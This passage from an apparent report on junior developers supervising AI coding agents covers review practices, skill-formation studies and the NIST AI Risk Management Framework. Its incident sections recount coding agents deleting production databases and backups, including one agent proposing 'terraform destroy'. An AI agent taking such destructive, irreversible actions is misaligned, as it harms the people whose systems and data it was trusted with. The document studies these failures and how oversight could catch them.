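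Some testimony does link failures to junior staff. Engineers told Nolan that companies were giving junior or less technical staff work that seniors used to do. One engineer at a London software company said that much of what these staff built broke often, and that someone far better paid then had to fix it. This account of poor code is plausible, but it comes from an anonymous colleague and doesn't describe a particular outage.

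Public incident databases can't settle the question either. Lemkin and Crane both ran companies that lost a database to an agent, but the AI Incident Database lists Lemkin as a person harmed and Replit as the deployer, while its page *Jer Crane* lists Crane as a deployer. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, although Railway had restored the data by the day before the entry's date. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes Grigorev's loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Those categories fit his account, but they would fit a beginner's mistake equally well.

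To show that an operator's inexperience contributed to an incident, a report would have to record separately the operator's years of work, coding proficiency, knowledge of the problem and familiarity with the system. It would also have to record what instruction the operator gave, what the agent showed the operator before the damage, who chose the permissions and who else approved the change. An investigator could then ask whether a more experienced person with the same information and access would have stopped the change. Companies could record all this without naming anyone.

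Whether juniors cause more outages in general is a question about rates. If juniors and seniors cause $I_J$ and $I_S$ outages while directing $N_J$ and $N_S$ agent tasks on live systems, the relative risk is

$$\frac{I_J / N_J}{I_S / N_S}$$

Suppose juniors direct 30% of the tasks and cause 45% of the outages. Their risk per task is then about 1.9 times that of seniors, which we couldn't work out from their share of outages alone. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but even a complete list of such cases wouldn't show how many tasks went well.

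The comparison would also have to account for access and the difficulty of the work. Seniors often have wider permissions, so a mistake that would give a junior an error message may cause an outage when a senior makes it. An executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's database if deployed. Records of near misses like this one, including who directed the change and who caught it, would help identify differences between operators that can't be seen from outages alone.

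A company could also replay an incident. It could show the screens Grigorev saw, including the agent's proposal to run `terraform destroy`, to operators with different levels of experience and count how many in each group stop to check the state file.

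## Senior approval and peer review: what they catch and what they cost

A company that doesn't trust a junior operator to spot every fault in an agent's change can add a second check. It can require a senior's approval, accept a review from any colleague, ask for review only when a change looks risky, or have another AI model review the change. Nobody seems to have measured whether seniors catch more faults in agent-written code than other colleagues do. Existing measurements cover what automated reviewers catch and how much extra work agents create for human reviewers.

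### What each check can catch

The most useful reviewer knows what the operator doesn't, and rank is only a rough guide to who that is. A junior colleague who works on payments might question a migration that locks the payments table, while a senior who has just arrived from the games industry would not. But a senior may find it easier to refuse a change when a colleague has a deadline.

Human reviewers also raise matters that automated reviewers mostly don't. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about improving the code or finding defects, while people also commented on testing, asked questions to understand the change, and passed on knowledge. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who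 answered questions about how their reviewing had changed since the arrival of AI-assisted coding, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. In the shop's case, such a check would include asking whether it should retry charges at all.

Pull request review can't catch a command that the agent runs directly. When agents deleted Grigorev's course platform and the PocketOS database, there was no pull request for anyone to review. A second check would have had to apply to the agent's access or to the command itself.

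### How many bugs automated reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* has the best measurements of automated review. It traced 1,000 known bugs in 98 open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then had agents review those pull requests without telling them there was a bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

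Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half had surfaced only afterwards. The researchers chose this even split, so it doesn't show how often people catch bugs. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure better indicates what an automated reviewer adds to a human one. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody ever found, so the agents' true detection rates are probably lower.

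The reviewing agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further bugs from two large private codebases. Agents did much better on bugs that were visible in the changed lines, which made up 46% of the bugs in the open-source projects and 23% in the private code. The migration's lock is not visible in the changed lines, because it depends on the size of a live table. Agents also did worse on larger changes, and some were misled by inaccurate descriptions of the change. If a junior's agent wrongly writes in the pull request that retrying a charge is safe, the reviewing agent may be misled too.

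A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took around ten minutes, which makes it a cheap extra check. But the benchmark counts only the bugs an agent found, not its false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and we don't know how many of the uncounted ones were useful. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The AI's suggestions may have been worse, or developers may find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague.

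### Why 180% more commits became 30% more releases

Review is one of several human steps that limit how much a company gains from faster coding, and Demirer and colleagues measured their combined effect. They took their comparison developers from a year earlier because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so each comparison developer must have opened a pull request on the matching date. The study compared each developer's output with their own average over the 11 weeks before adoption. The table shows the extra growth in output among adopters 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

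| Output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not applicable |

The gains from all three kinds of tool add up to about 180% for commits and 30% for releases. This comparison slightly overstates how much of the gain is lost between commits and releases, because asynchronous agents can't publish releases and so add only to commits. Without them, the gain in commits is still about 140%.

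The developers chose when to adopt, so a burst of enthusiasm could explain some of the gain. To test this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, had a lasting effect of 23%. So enthusiasm probably can't explain most of the 109% gain for synchronous agents.

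Less active developers gained more in percentage terms. With synchronous agents, weekly commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, from an average of 0.4, and by 62% among the most active quarter, from about 21. That is roughly one extra commit a week for the least active and 13 for the most active. With asynchronous agents, the gains were 105% and 7%. These groups are a poor substitute for juniors and seniors, since a senior engineer whose employer keeps its code private would look inactive on public GitHub.

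Releasing more software also didn't lead to more use. New iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the new apps are poor, or users haven't found them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output is multiplied by $A$ and human effort stays the same, this stage's output is multiplied by

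$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight on the earlier stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of human effort. If $\sigma$ is zero, more output can't make up for the shortage at all. The researchers estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

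As an illustration, suppose that code and human effort have equal weights, so $\theta$ is 0.5. An increase of 180% in commits makes $A$ equal to 2.8, and with $\sigma$ at 0.25, $\rho$ is −3. Output then rises to only

$$\left[0.5 \times 2.8^{-3} + 0.5\right]^{-1/3} \approx 1.24$$

times its old level. However much code the agents write, output can never exceed $0.5^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$ times that level. If the company also increased human effort by half, output would rise to about 1.8 times. A company in this position would gain far more from another reviewer than from another agent. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports similar advice from Demirer, who suggests smaller teams and more resources for the late stages, such as merging and releasing.

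The equal weights are only for illustration. The researchers' best fit gives the earlier stage a weight of 0.75, which raises the limit at each stage to about 1.59 times. They fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The model underpredicts the effect of synchronous agents on files, commits and pull requests, so agents seem to help at those stages directly. The data covers people who adopted the tools by the end of 2025, so today's agents may have raised the limit further.

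### A review queue with too many changes

The production function holds human effort fixed, but reviewers can also keep up by reading less carefully. Suppose the shop's developers used to submit 12 changes a day and now submit 30 with agents. The reviewers have time to review 20 properly. If $N$ is the number of changes, $f$ the share that are faulty and $d$ the share of faults that reviewers catch, the number of faults that escape each day is

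$$E = N f (1 - d)$$

If 5% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faults, 0.12 faults get through each day at 12 changes a day, or about one every eight days. If reviewers hurry to keep up with 30 changes a day and catch only 60%, 0.6 faults get through each day, or three in a five-day week. That is five times as many faults from 2.5 times as many changes, even though juniors and their agents still get 5% of changes wrong. If reviewers don't hurry, the queue grows by 10 changes a day.

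An automated reviewer that caught 64% of the faults people missed, as Opus 5 did on open-source code, would reduce the faults that escape review to about 0.2 a day. The reduction would be smaller on private code, and smaller still if people read less because they expected it to catch the rest.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar strain on reviewers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and by April 2026 the company had roughly reached it. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment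 fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Faults do not seem to have risen as they did in the invented example. The company reverted a slightly smaller share of changes, and follow-up fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though many defects and outages do not lead to a revert. Automated review may have made up for the lost human attention, or much of the old human review may have caught little. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

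*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users accounted for it. Among people who submitted very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell below 30%.

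### Approval fatigue

Reviewers may also check less because they have got used to approving. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

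Pull requests stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier work. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers have less to say about changes they are happy to approve. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. A company could test for fatigue directly by occasionally adding known faults to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

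Automated review does not seem to relieve the pressure on its own. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who did not. However, developers with the heaviest loads may be more likely to use AI, which could hide a real benefit.

### The case for and against senior approval

The argument for senior approval is that a senior who has seen a payments table lock up will think to ask about it, while a junior may not know it can happen. A rule requiring senior approval is also easy to state and enforce, which may be part of its appeal to a company that has just had an outage. The Financial Times reported such a rule at Amazon, although Amazon denies it.

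Requiring senior approval can overload the seniors, because there are few of them. Suppose that the shop can do 20 proper reviews a day, eight of them by seniors, and that juniors submit 18 of the 30 daily changes. If only seniors could approve juniors' work, they would have more than twice as many changes as they can read properly, while the other reviewers would have just enough time for the remaining 12. The seniors would probably respond by reading each change less thoroughly, and juniors' work would then be approved without much senior judgment.

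Some evidence suggests that AI already moves work onto experienced people. Xu and Poonacha K. (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects after GitHub Copilot arrived. Productivity rose, mostly among less experienced contributors, but core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the whole drop in their own coding. AI-assisted code also needed more rework to meet the projects' standards, which may explain some of the rest.

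Senior approval could also make operators less careful, because they know someone else will check their changes. Suppose an operator working alone catches half the faults in her agent's changes, but only 20% once she knows a senior must approve them. If the senior catches 60% of the remaining faults, 32% escape, which is fewer than the 50% that escaped when she worked alone. If the senior is tired and catches only 20% of them, then 64% escape, and the company would have been safer without the approval rule. With these numbers, approval helps only if the senior catches more than 37.5% of the faults that reach her.

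Nobody seems to have measured whether approval rules have this effect, but reviewers do complain about authors who take too little responsibility for AI-written code. Newman and colleagues list poor stewardship by authors among the burdens they heard about in interviews. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. They call the explaining and testing that an author leaves to the reviewer "reviewability debt". The respondents didn't reject changes just because AI had written them. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond the automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and look after the code after it was merged.

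A junior can supply all of these. For newcomers' AI-written changes, the respondents gave more weight to how the person took part in the current review than to reputation alone. These are survey answers, and reviewers may behave differently when busy. But the answers suggest requiring the author to explain the change and show how she tested it before anyone else spends time on it, which would take less of seniors' time than requiring their approval. Newman and colleagues similarly recommend that authors work through an AI review before they submit a change.

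### Review that follows blast radius

It makes more sense to base the amount of review on the damage a change could do than on the author's rank. A senior's change can lock the payments table just as easily as a junior's, while a junior's correction to a help page can do little harm. Basing review on risk also saves reviewers' time, but only if the company can tell which changes are safe.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, a system called RADAR that lets some changes through without prior human review. RADAR first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code covered by financial-reporting rules. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at eight out of ten or higher. For changes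 that people submit, only the 5% with the lowest estimated risk qualify by default. The limit rises to 20% for some automated sources and to 50% for those with a good safety record.

Meta considers who wrote the change, but its published requirements are modest. An author must hold an eligible job or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and their team must have someone on call for problems. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. Many junior engineers would presumably qualify, and a senior engineer whose change scored as risky would still need a human reviewer.

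By the time Adams and colleagues at Meta reported on it, RADAR had let through about 331,000 changes. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR approves only changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people do. They do suggest that Meta can identify a large group of changes that need little human attention. A small company might not be able to copy the result, because Meta has unusually extensive testing and releases changes gradually.

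Sorting the shop's queue by risk would let reviewers check 20 changes properly and pass the 10 safest without review. If the sorting were no better than chance, those 10 would contain 0.5 faults a day and the reviewers would miss another 0.2. That total of 0.7 is worse than the 0.6 that escaped when the reviewers hurried through everything. If the 10 contained only 0.1 faults, the total would fall to 0.38. Sorting reduces escaped faults as long as fewer than 3.75% of the unreviewed changes are faulty, compared with 5% overall, so it doesn't have to be very accurate. A fault in a low-risk change should also do less damage.

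The worst error in routing changes by risk is to classify a dangerous one as safe, which *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* identifies as the method's main weakness. Judging risk by size can lead to this error, because a small change can be dangerous. The shop's migration is a single command that a reviewer could approve in a minute. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a model that uses simple features, such as file types and the size of a change, to predict which agent pull requests will take the most work to review, rather than which are dangerous. Checking the top 20% of its list would catch 69% of the most laborious ones.

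The shop could catch the migration with a simple written rule that someone who knows PostgreSQL must review any change to the structure of a live table, whoever wrote it. The reviewer would often be a senior, since seniors are more likely to know PostgreSQL, but the database specialist's own migrations would also need a second reader. Someone would still have to keep the list of changes that require review up to date, and a list based on past outages may miss other dangerous changes.

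## Whether junior developers learn to supervise while using AI

Companies that rely on seniors to review agents' work will eventually need today's juniors to replace those seniors. Developers have usually learned to spot faults by writing code, breaking it and repairing it, and agents now do much of that work. In short experiments, people who let AI write their code learned less and understood the code less well. Nobody seems to have followed junior developers long enough to find out whether those who use AI become worse supervisors.

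### What developers learned by doing the work

*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) calls the knowledge people pick up while solving problems "incidental learning". A developer who writes the shop's payments migration by hand might read about table locks along the way and remember them the next time. If an agent writes the migration in a minute, she has no reason to read about locks.

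Juniors also used to learn by asking colleagues. In 12 of the 13 accounts from junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), the developers now asked AI instead of seniors how to implement something. They still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and architecture. Asking AI saves seniors' time, but a senior who hears a small question about syntax can sometimes tell that the whole approach is wrong.

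Losing a skill matters here only if supervisors need it. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they read documentation and broke problems into parts less when they used AI. The researchers say they don't know whether breaking problems down is important for directing AI. Forgetting syntax probably matters little for supervision. Losing the ability to debug seems more serious, because an operator who can't work out why a program fails also can't tell whether the agent's explanation is right.

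### Anthropic's trial of learning with an AI assistant

The best-known evidence is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic's research fellowship. The trial recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply over a network.

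Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that runs alongside other functions, then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The "17% lower" score in most summaries is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

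The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the median participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the median AI user ran into only one. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not pre-register the breakdown by question type, and each type had only a few questions.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had one to three years of experience, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. The trial is therefore better evidence about programmers learning something new than about juniors in particular. Still, participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so there is no sign that juniors are an exception.

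Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
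| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only conceptual questions scored about as well as those without AI, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so slowing people down may not help unless it makes them think.

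The trial tested a chat assistant, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. They received a flat fee and instructions to work fast, and had no reason to need Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents require even less human participation, but the trial didn't test this. It also didn't measure how much participants would remember a year later, or how well they would catch an agent's mistakes with help from another AI model.

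### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small browser game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features to it without the agent.

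Agent users built more accurate games in less time but understood their code much less well. The gap in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered a large effect. Among agent users, students who knew little about web programming produced games as accurate as those of students who knew a lot but scored lower on comprehension, so a manager couldn't have told from the finished games alone which students understood them.

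When the students extended their code without the agent, the agent and chatbot groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues argue that agent users started with better code but were held back by weaker understanding. Part of their evidence is that agent users did worse once the comparison adjusts for the quality of the first version. But chatbot users who reached the same quality had done more of the work themselves, and were probably stronger programmers in ways that a 12-question background quiz would miss.

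Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt. But the file-by-file group had only seven students, and they knew more beforehand. They still scored below the average for chatbot users, so careful reading may not fully replace writing the code.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four professional engineers, one from each experience band, use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention to the plan, less while the agent worked, and little to the finished code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, though they had little reason to count them in a script that worked. A sample this small can't show whether juniors disengage more than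 seniors.

### How juniors and seniors divide decisions with agents

In the summer of 2025, Feng, Yun and Wang studied 10 juniors with at most a year of full-time experience and 10 seniors with at least five years (*From Junior to Senior*, 2026). Five of the seniors helped design a debugging task. The juniors then had 30 minutes to fix three bugs in an unfamiliar web application using Cursor, and the other five seniors reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

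Company rules often determined what an agent could do, regardless of anyone's preferences. Of the 20 engineers, 16 said their employer actively encouraged AI use. On familiar code, juniors and seniors worked in similar ways, giving the agent small tasks and checking the results. On unfamiliar code, seniors said they used AI to explain the system, compare designs or suggest ideas, but made the design decisions themselves. Juniors tended either to let the agent take over or to reject all its changes.

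Five of the 10 juniors fixed all three bugs, but one at each extreme of reliance on the agent did worse. The first relied on it heavily and fixed a single bug. The second mostly asked it conceptual questions, avoided letting it edit code, and fixed none. Asking conceptual questions worked well in Anthropic's trial, but participants there were learning one small library, while these juniors had half an hour to understand a whole application.

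The seniors wanted juniors to learn how the parts of a system connect, to read a lot of code, and to form a theory of what is wrong before asking for help. One complained that juniors routinely report that something doesn't work without guessing why. The reviewers also wanted smaller changes, accompanying tests, and more use of basic tools such as logs and debuggers. Several seniors said they had learned from their own failures, and one of them had taken down a production database. Like any good safeguard, an agent could deprive a junior of some of those failures.

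The juniors shared some of these worries. After the task, six of the 10 rated their ability to code without AI lower than they had before it. They may have become more realistic about their skills rather than less skilled. Feng and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, because the researchers watched the juniors work, while the seniors mostly described their habits from memory.

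### The case that AI speeds up learning

Frank Nagle, an economist at MIT, argues that AI helps juniors build skills and take on responsibility sooner. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, studied open-source developers before and after some of them received free access to GitHub Copilot. Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* reports that the study covered 187,000 developers. Those with access increased the share of their time spent on coding by 12.4% and their exposure to new programming languages by nearly 22%. Less experienced developers increased their coding time the most.

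The study measured what developers did, not what they knew afterwards. More practice and variety should help people learn, but someone can publish code in a new language without being able to debug it. Copilot was an autocomplete tool at the time, so users still wrote much of the code themselves. GitHub gave free access to people working on highly ranked projects, and even the less experienced among them were probably more capable than a typical new employee.

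The same developers collaborated with their peers nearly 80% less. Nagle notes that they waste less time this way but also lose valuable contact with colleagues. The loss could be serious for juniors, because code review is one of the main ways they learn what seniors worry about.

Some of the people Feng and colleagues interviewed support Nagle's view. Two juniors said AI gave them more time to discuss design with colleagues, and one senior thought juniors could now make mistakes faster and learn from them. Another said that some seniors direct AI less well than juniors who started their careers with it. That is a single remark, but *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* also found that developers' understanding of AI-written code depended on whether they had written it or shared its conventions, not on seniority. The paper concludes that directing AI is a trainable skill that senior developers don't reliably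 have.

Juniors may therefore become better at directing agents but worse at diagnosing faults in their code. Supervising a production system requires both skills. In *Our research shows it's a profound strategic error to cut entry-level jobs*, Nagle (2025) argues that companies should keep hiring juniors.

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, according to Stanford figures cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). Whatever the cause, this may leave fewer developers to train as future supervisors.

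### Whether the loss lasts

Large datasets on AI use don't record learning outcomes, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a 10-week experiment in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building web interfaces. Students who relied more on AI learned less, though those who were already struggling may have relied on it more.

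*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs that AI was replacing their practice. Users who showed stronger signs of this tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The researchers suggest that these competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice. The result is consistent with Anthropic's trial, but it is a correlation, and solving contest puzzles is quite different from running a payments service.

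### Training juniors to explain and repair an agent's code

The most relevant test of training is in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026). Sankaranarayanan randomly divided 78 novices into three equal groups and gave them 90 minutes to build a course-enrolment app. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and the third had to explain each substantial block of AI-written code before adding it to the app. A second AI model scored these explanations and asked guiding questions when one was too shallow.

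Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and planted a bug in each app. The app no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so courses appeared on screen and later vanished. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug. The shop's payments change could fail in a similar way, by assuming an unconfirmed outcome.

| Group | Average score for the app | Average building time | Fixed the bug |
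|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

Requiring explanations added about 16 minutes and preserved most of people's ability to repair the app. But the standard prompt asked how the code handled "state updates", and the planted bug was a fault in how it handled them. The requirement may have pointed people towards this bug without making them better at finding others. The test also came immediately after the building phase, so it can't show lasting learning.

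Most participants found the requirement annoying at first, and a developer with a deadline might look for a way around it. Mehra and colleagues propose a gentler tool, SHIELD, which watches a coding agent and offers questions and short lessons in a side panel that the developer can choose to open. No user study has tested it yet, and busy juniors could easily ignore it. Feng and colleagues suggest that juniors submit two or three key prompts with each change and a short rationale they wrote themselves. They haven't tested this as a regular practice, and one of their seniors disliked the idea of scrutinising prompts.

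Some juniors already set themselves similar rules. One developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* won't use a function until she understands the reason for it. These rules cost a company nothing, but they depend on each junior's discipline when work is urgent.

No trial seems to have tested staged responsibility, in which a junior gains wider permissions as she shows she can use them safely. However, the experiments suggest what a company should check before widening her access. Finished tasks are a poor guide, because novices with an agent can match the output of people who understand far more. The company could instead ask her to explain what a migration will do to the live payments table, and to find a fault planted in a test copy of her agent's code.

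## Operator proficiency and oversight in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

A company that tests juniors before widening their access has to decide what counts as passing. The main US guidance on such decisions is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST encourages companies to define how proficient an AI system's operators should be and to assess whether they are, but it lets each company set the standard.

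### A voluntary framework with four functions

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*). It covers the use of AI systems as well as their design, so it applies to a company that buys its coding agent from Anthropic. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers what a system is for, where it will run and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the company does about the results, including whether to go ahead with the system at all.

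Each function contains numbered provisions, such as Map 3.4, that describe an outcome without prescribing a method. A Playbook suggests actions for each provision, and NIST lets companies use as many or as few as they like. In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile with further suggestions for the kind of AI that coding agents run on.

### Roles and training under Govern

Under Govern 2.1, a company documents who is responsible for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks and how those people communicate, and makes this clear throughout the company. In the Playbook, NIST suggests defining these responsibilities for a dozen kinds of role, from the board to testing and procurement. It also suggests managing testing separately from development, so that testers can force a correction.

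The person who sets a coding agent's permissions probably has the easiest role to overlook. Crane's overpowered token and, by Amazon's account, the misconfigured access role behind its December 2025 interruption were both mistakes in setting permissions. A document naming an owner for each agent's credentials would have given somebody a reason to check them, though it would not have prevented either mistake by itself.

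Govern 2.2 covers training in AI risk management for staff and partners, so that they can carry out their duties in line with company policy. The Playbook's training topics are relevant laws, possible harms, company policies and the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST suggests different training for technical roles, such as developers and operators, and for oversight roles, such as lawyers and auditors. It also suggests defining how staff can escalate a concern and telling them about substantial changes to an AI system. A new default that lets an agent act without asking would presumably be a substantial change.

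This training is about AI risk, so a junior operator could complete it without learning that a migration can lock a table. A company that wants junior operators to know this has to teach it separately.

Govern 3.2 covers policies that define and distinguish people's roles in "human-AI configurations" and in overseeing AI systems. The Playbook describes these configurations as mainly human teams that explicitly treat an AI system as a member. NIST suggests developing proficiency standards for people who operate a system and for those who oversee it.

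Coding agents blur that distinction because the operator is also the first person to oversee the agent's work. Copilot separates the two roles at code review by not letting the person who requested a pull request approve it. When an agent runs commands directly on a live system, the roles stay combined unless the company separates them.

NIST acknowledges that separate teams for development, risk management and auditing may be impractical for smaller organisations. It offers "effective challenge" as an alternative, in which experts with the authority to change an important decision question it first. Someone who works alone, as Grigorev does, can at most reserve the riskiest commands for himself.

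### Documented limits, proficiency and oversight under Map

Under Map 2.2, a company documents the limits of the AI system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help those people make decisions. *Map*, the NIST Playbook's page on the Map function, suggests recording the conditions that fall outside the system's intended use, testing people and AI together under realistic conditions, and checking whether users understand the output correctly.

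For the payments service, this document could be half a page. It might record that the agent can't see how large the live tables are, that the stand-in for the payment processor never loses a reply, and that another program retries failed charges every night. Each of these facts would have helped an operator catch one of the faults in the shop's changes, and a newcomer has no other easy way to learn them.

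Map 3.4 is the provision most relevant to junior operators. Under it, a company defines, assesses and documents its processes for making operators and practitioners proficient with the AI system's "performance and trustworthiness", along with any relevant technical standards and certifications. The provision doesn't mention the ability to write code or knowledge of whatever the AI is changing.

The Playbook partly fills this gap. NIST gives the example of doctors, who bring medical knowledge to an AI system and probably won't need to know data science. NIST sees the challenge in such settings as using practitioners' domain expertise without replacing it. This fits the finding that knowledge of the problem matters more than a software background for finishing a task with a coding agent. But the comparison with medicine is limited, because the domain expertise needed to change a live payments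 table includes databases as well as payments.

NIST suggests that companies identify the skills operators need, write training materials and develop procedures for certifying people to operate a system "within defined contexts of use". A company could therefore certify someone to operate a system for internal reports but not for the payments service. NIST's *Measure* also suggests defining metrics for operators' competence with the system and assessing that competence regularly.

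NIST's Generative AI Profile lists six more actions under Map 3.4. The right-hand column below gives one way to apply each to the payments service.

| Action in the Generative AI Profile | Possible use on the payments service |
|---|---|
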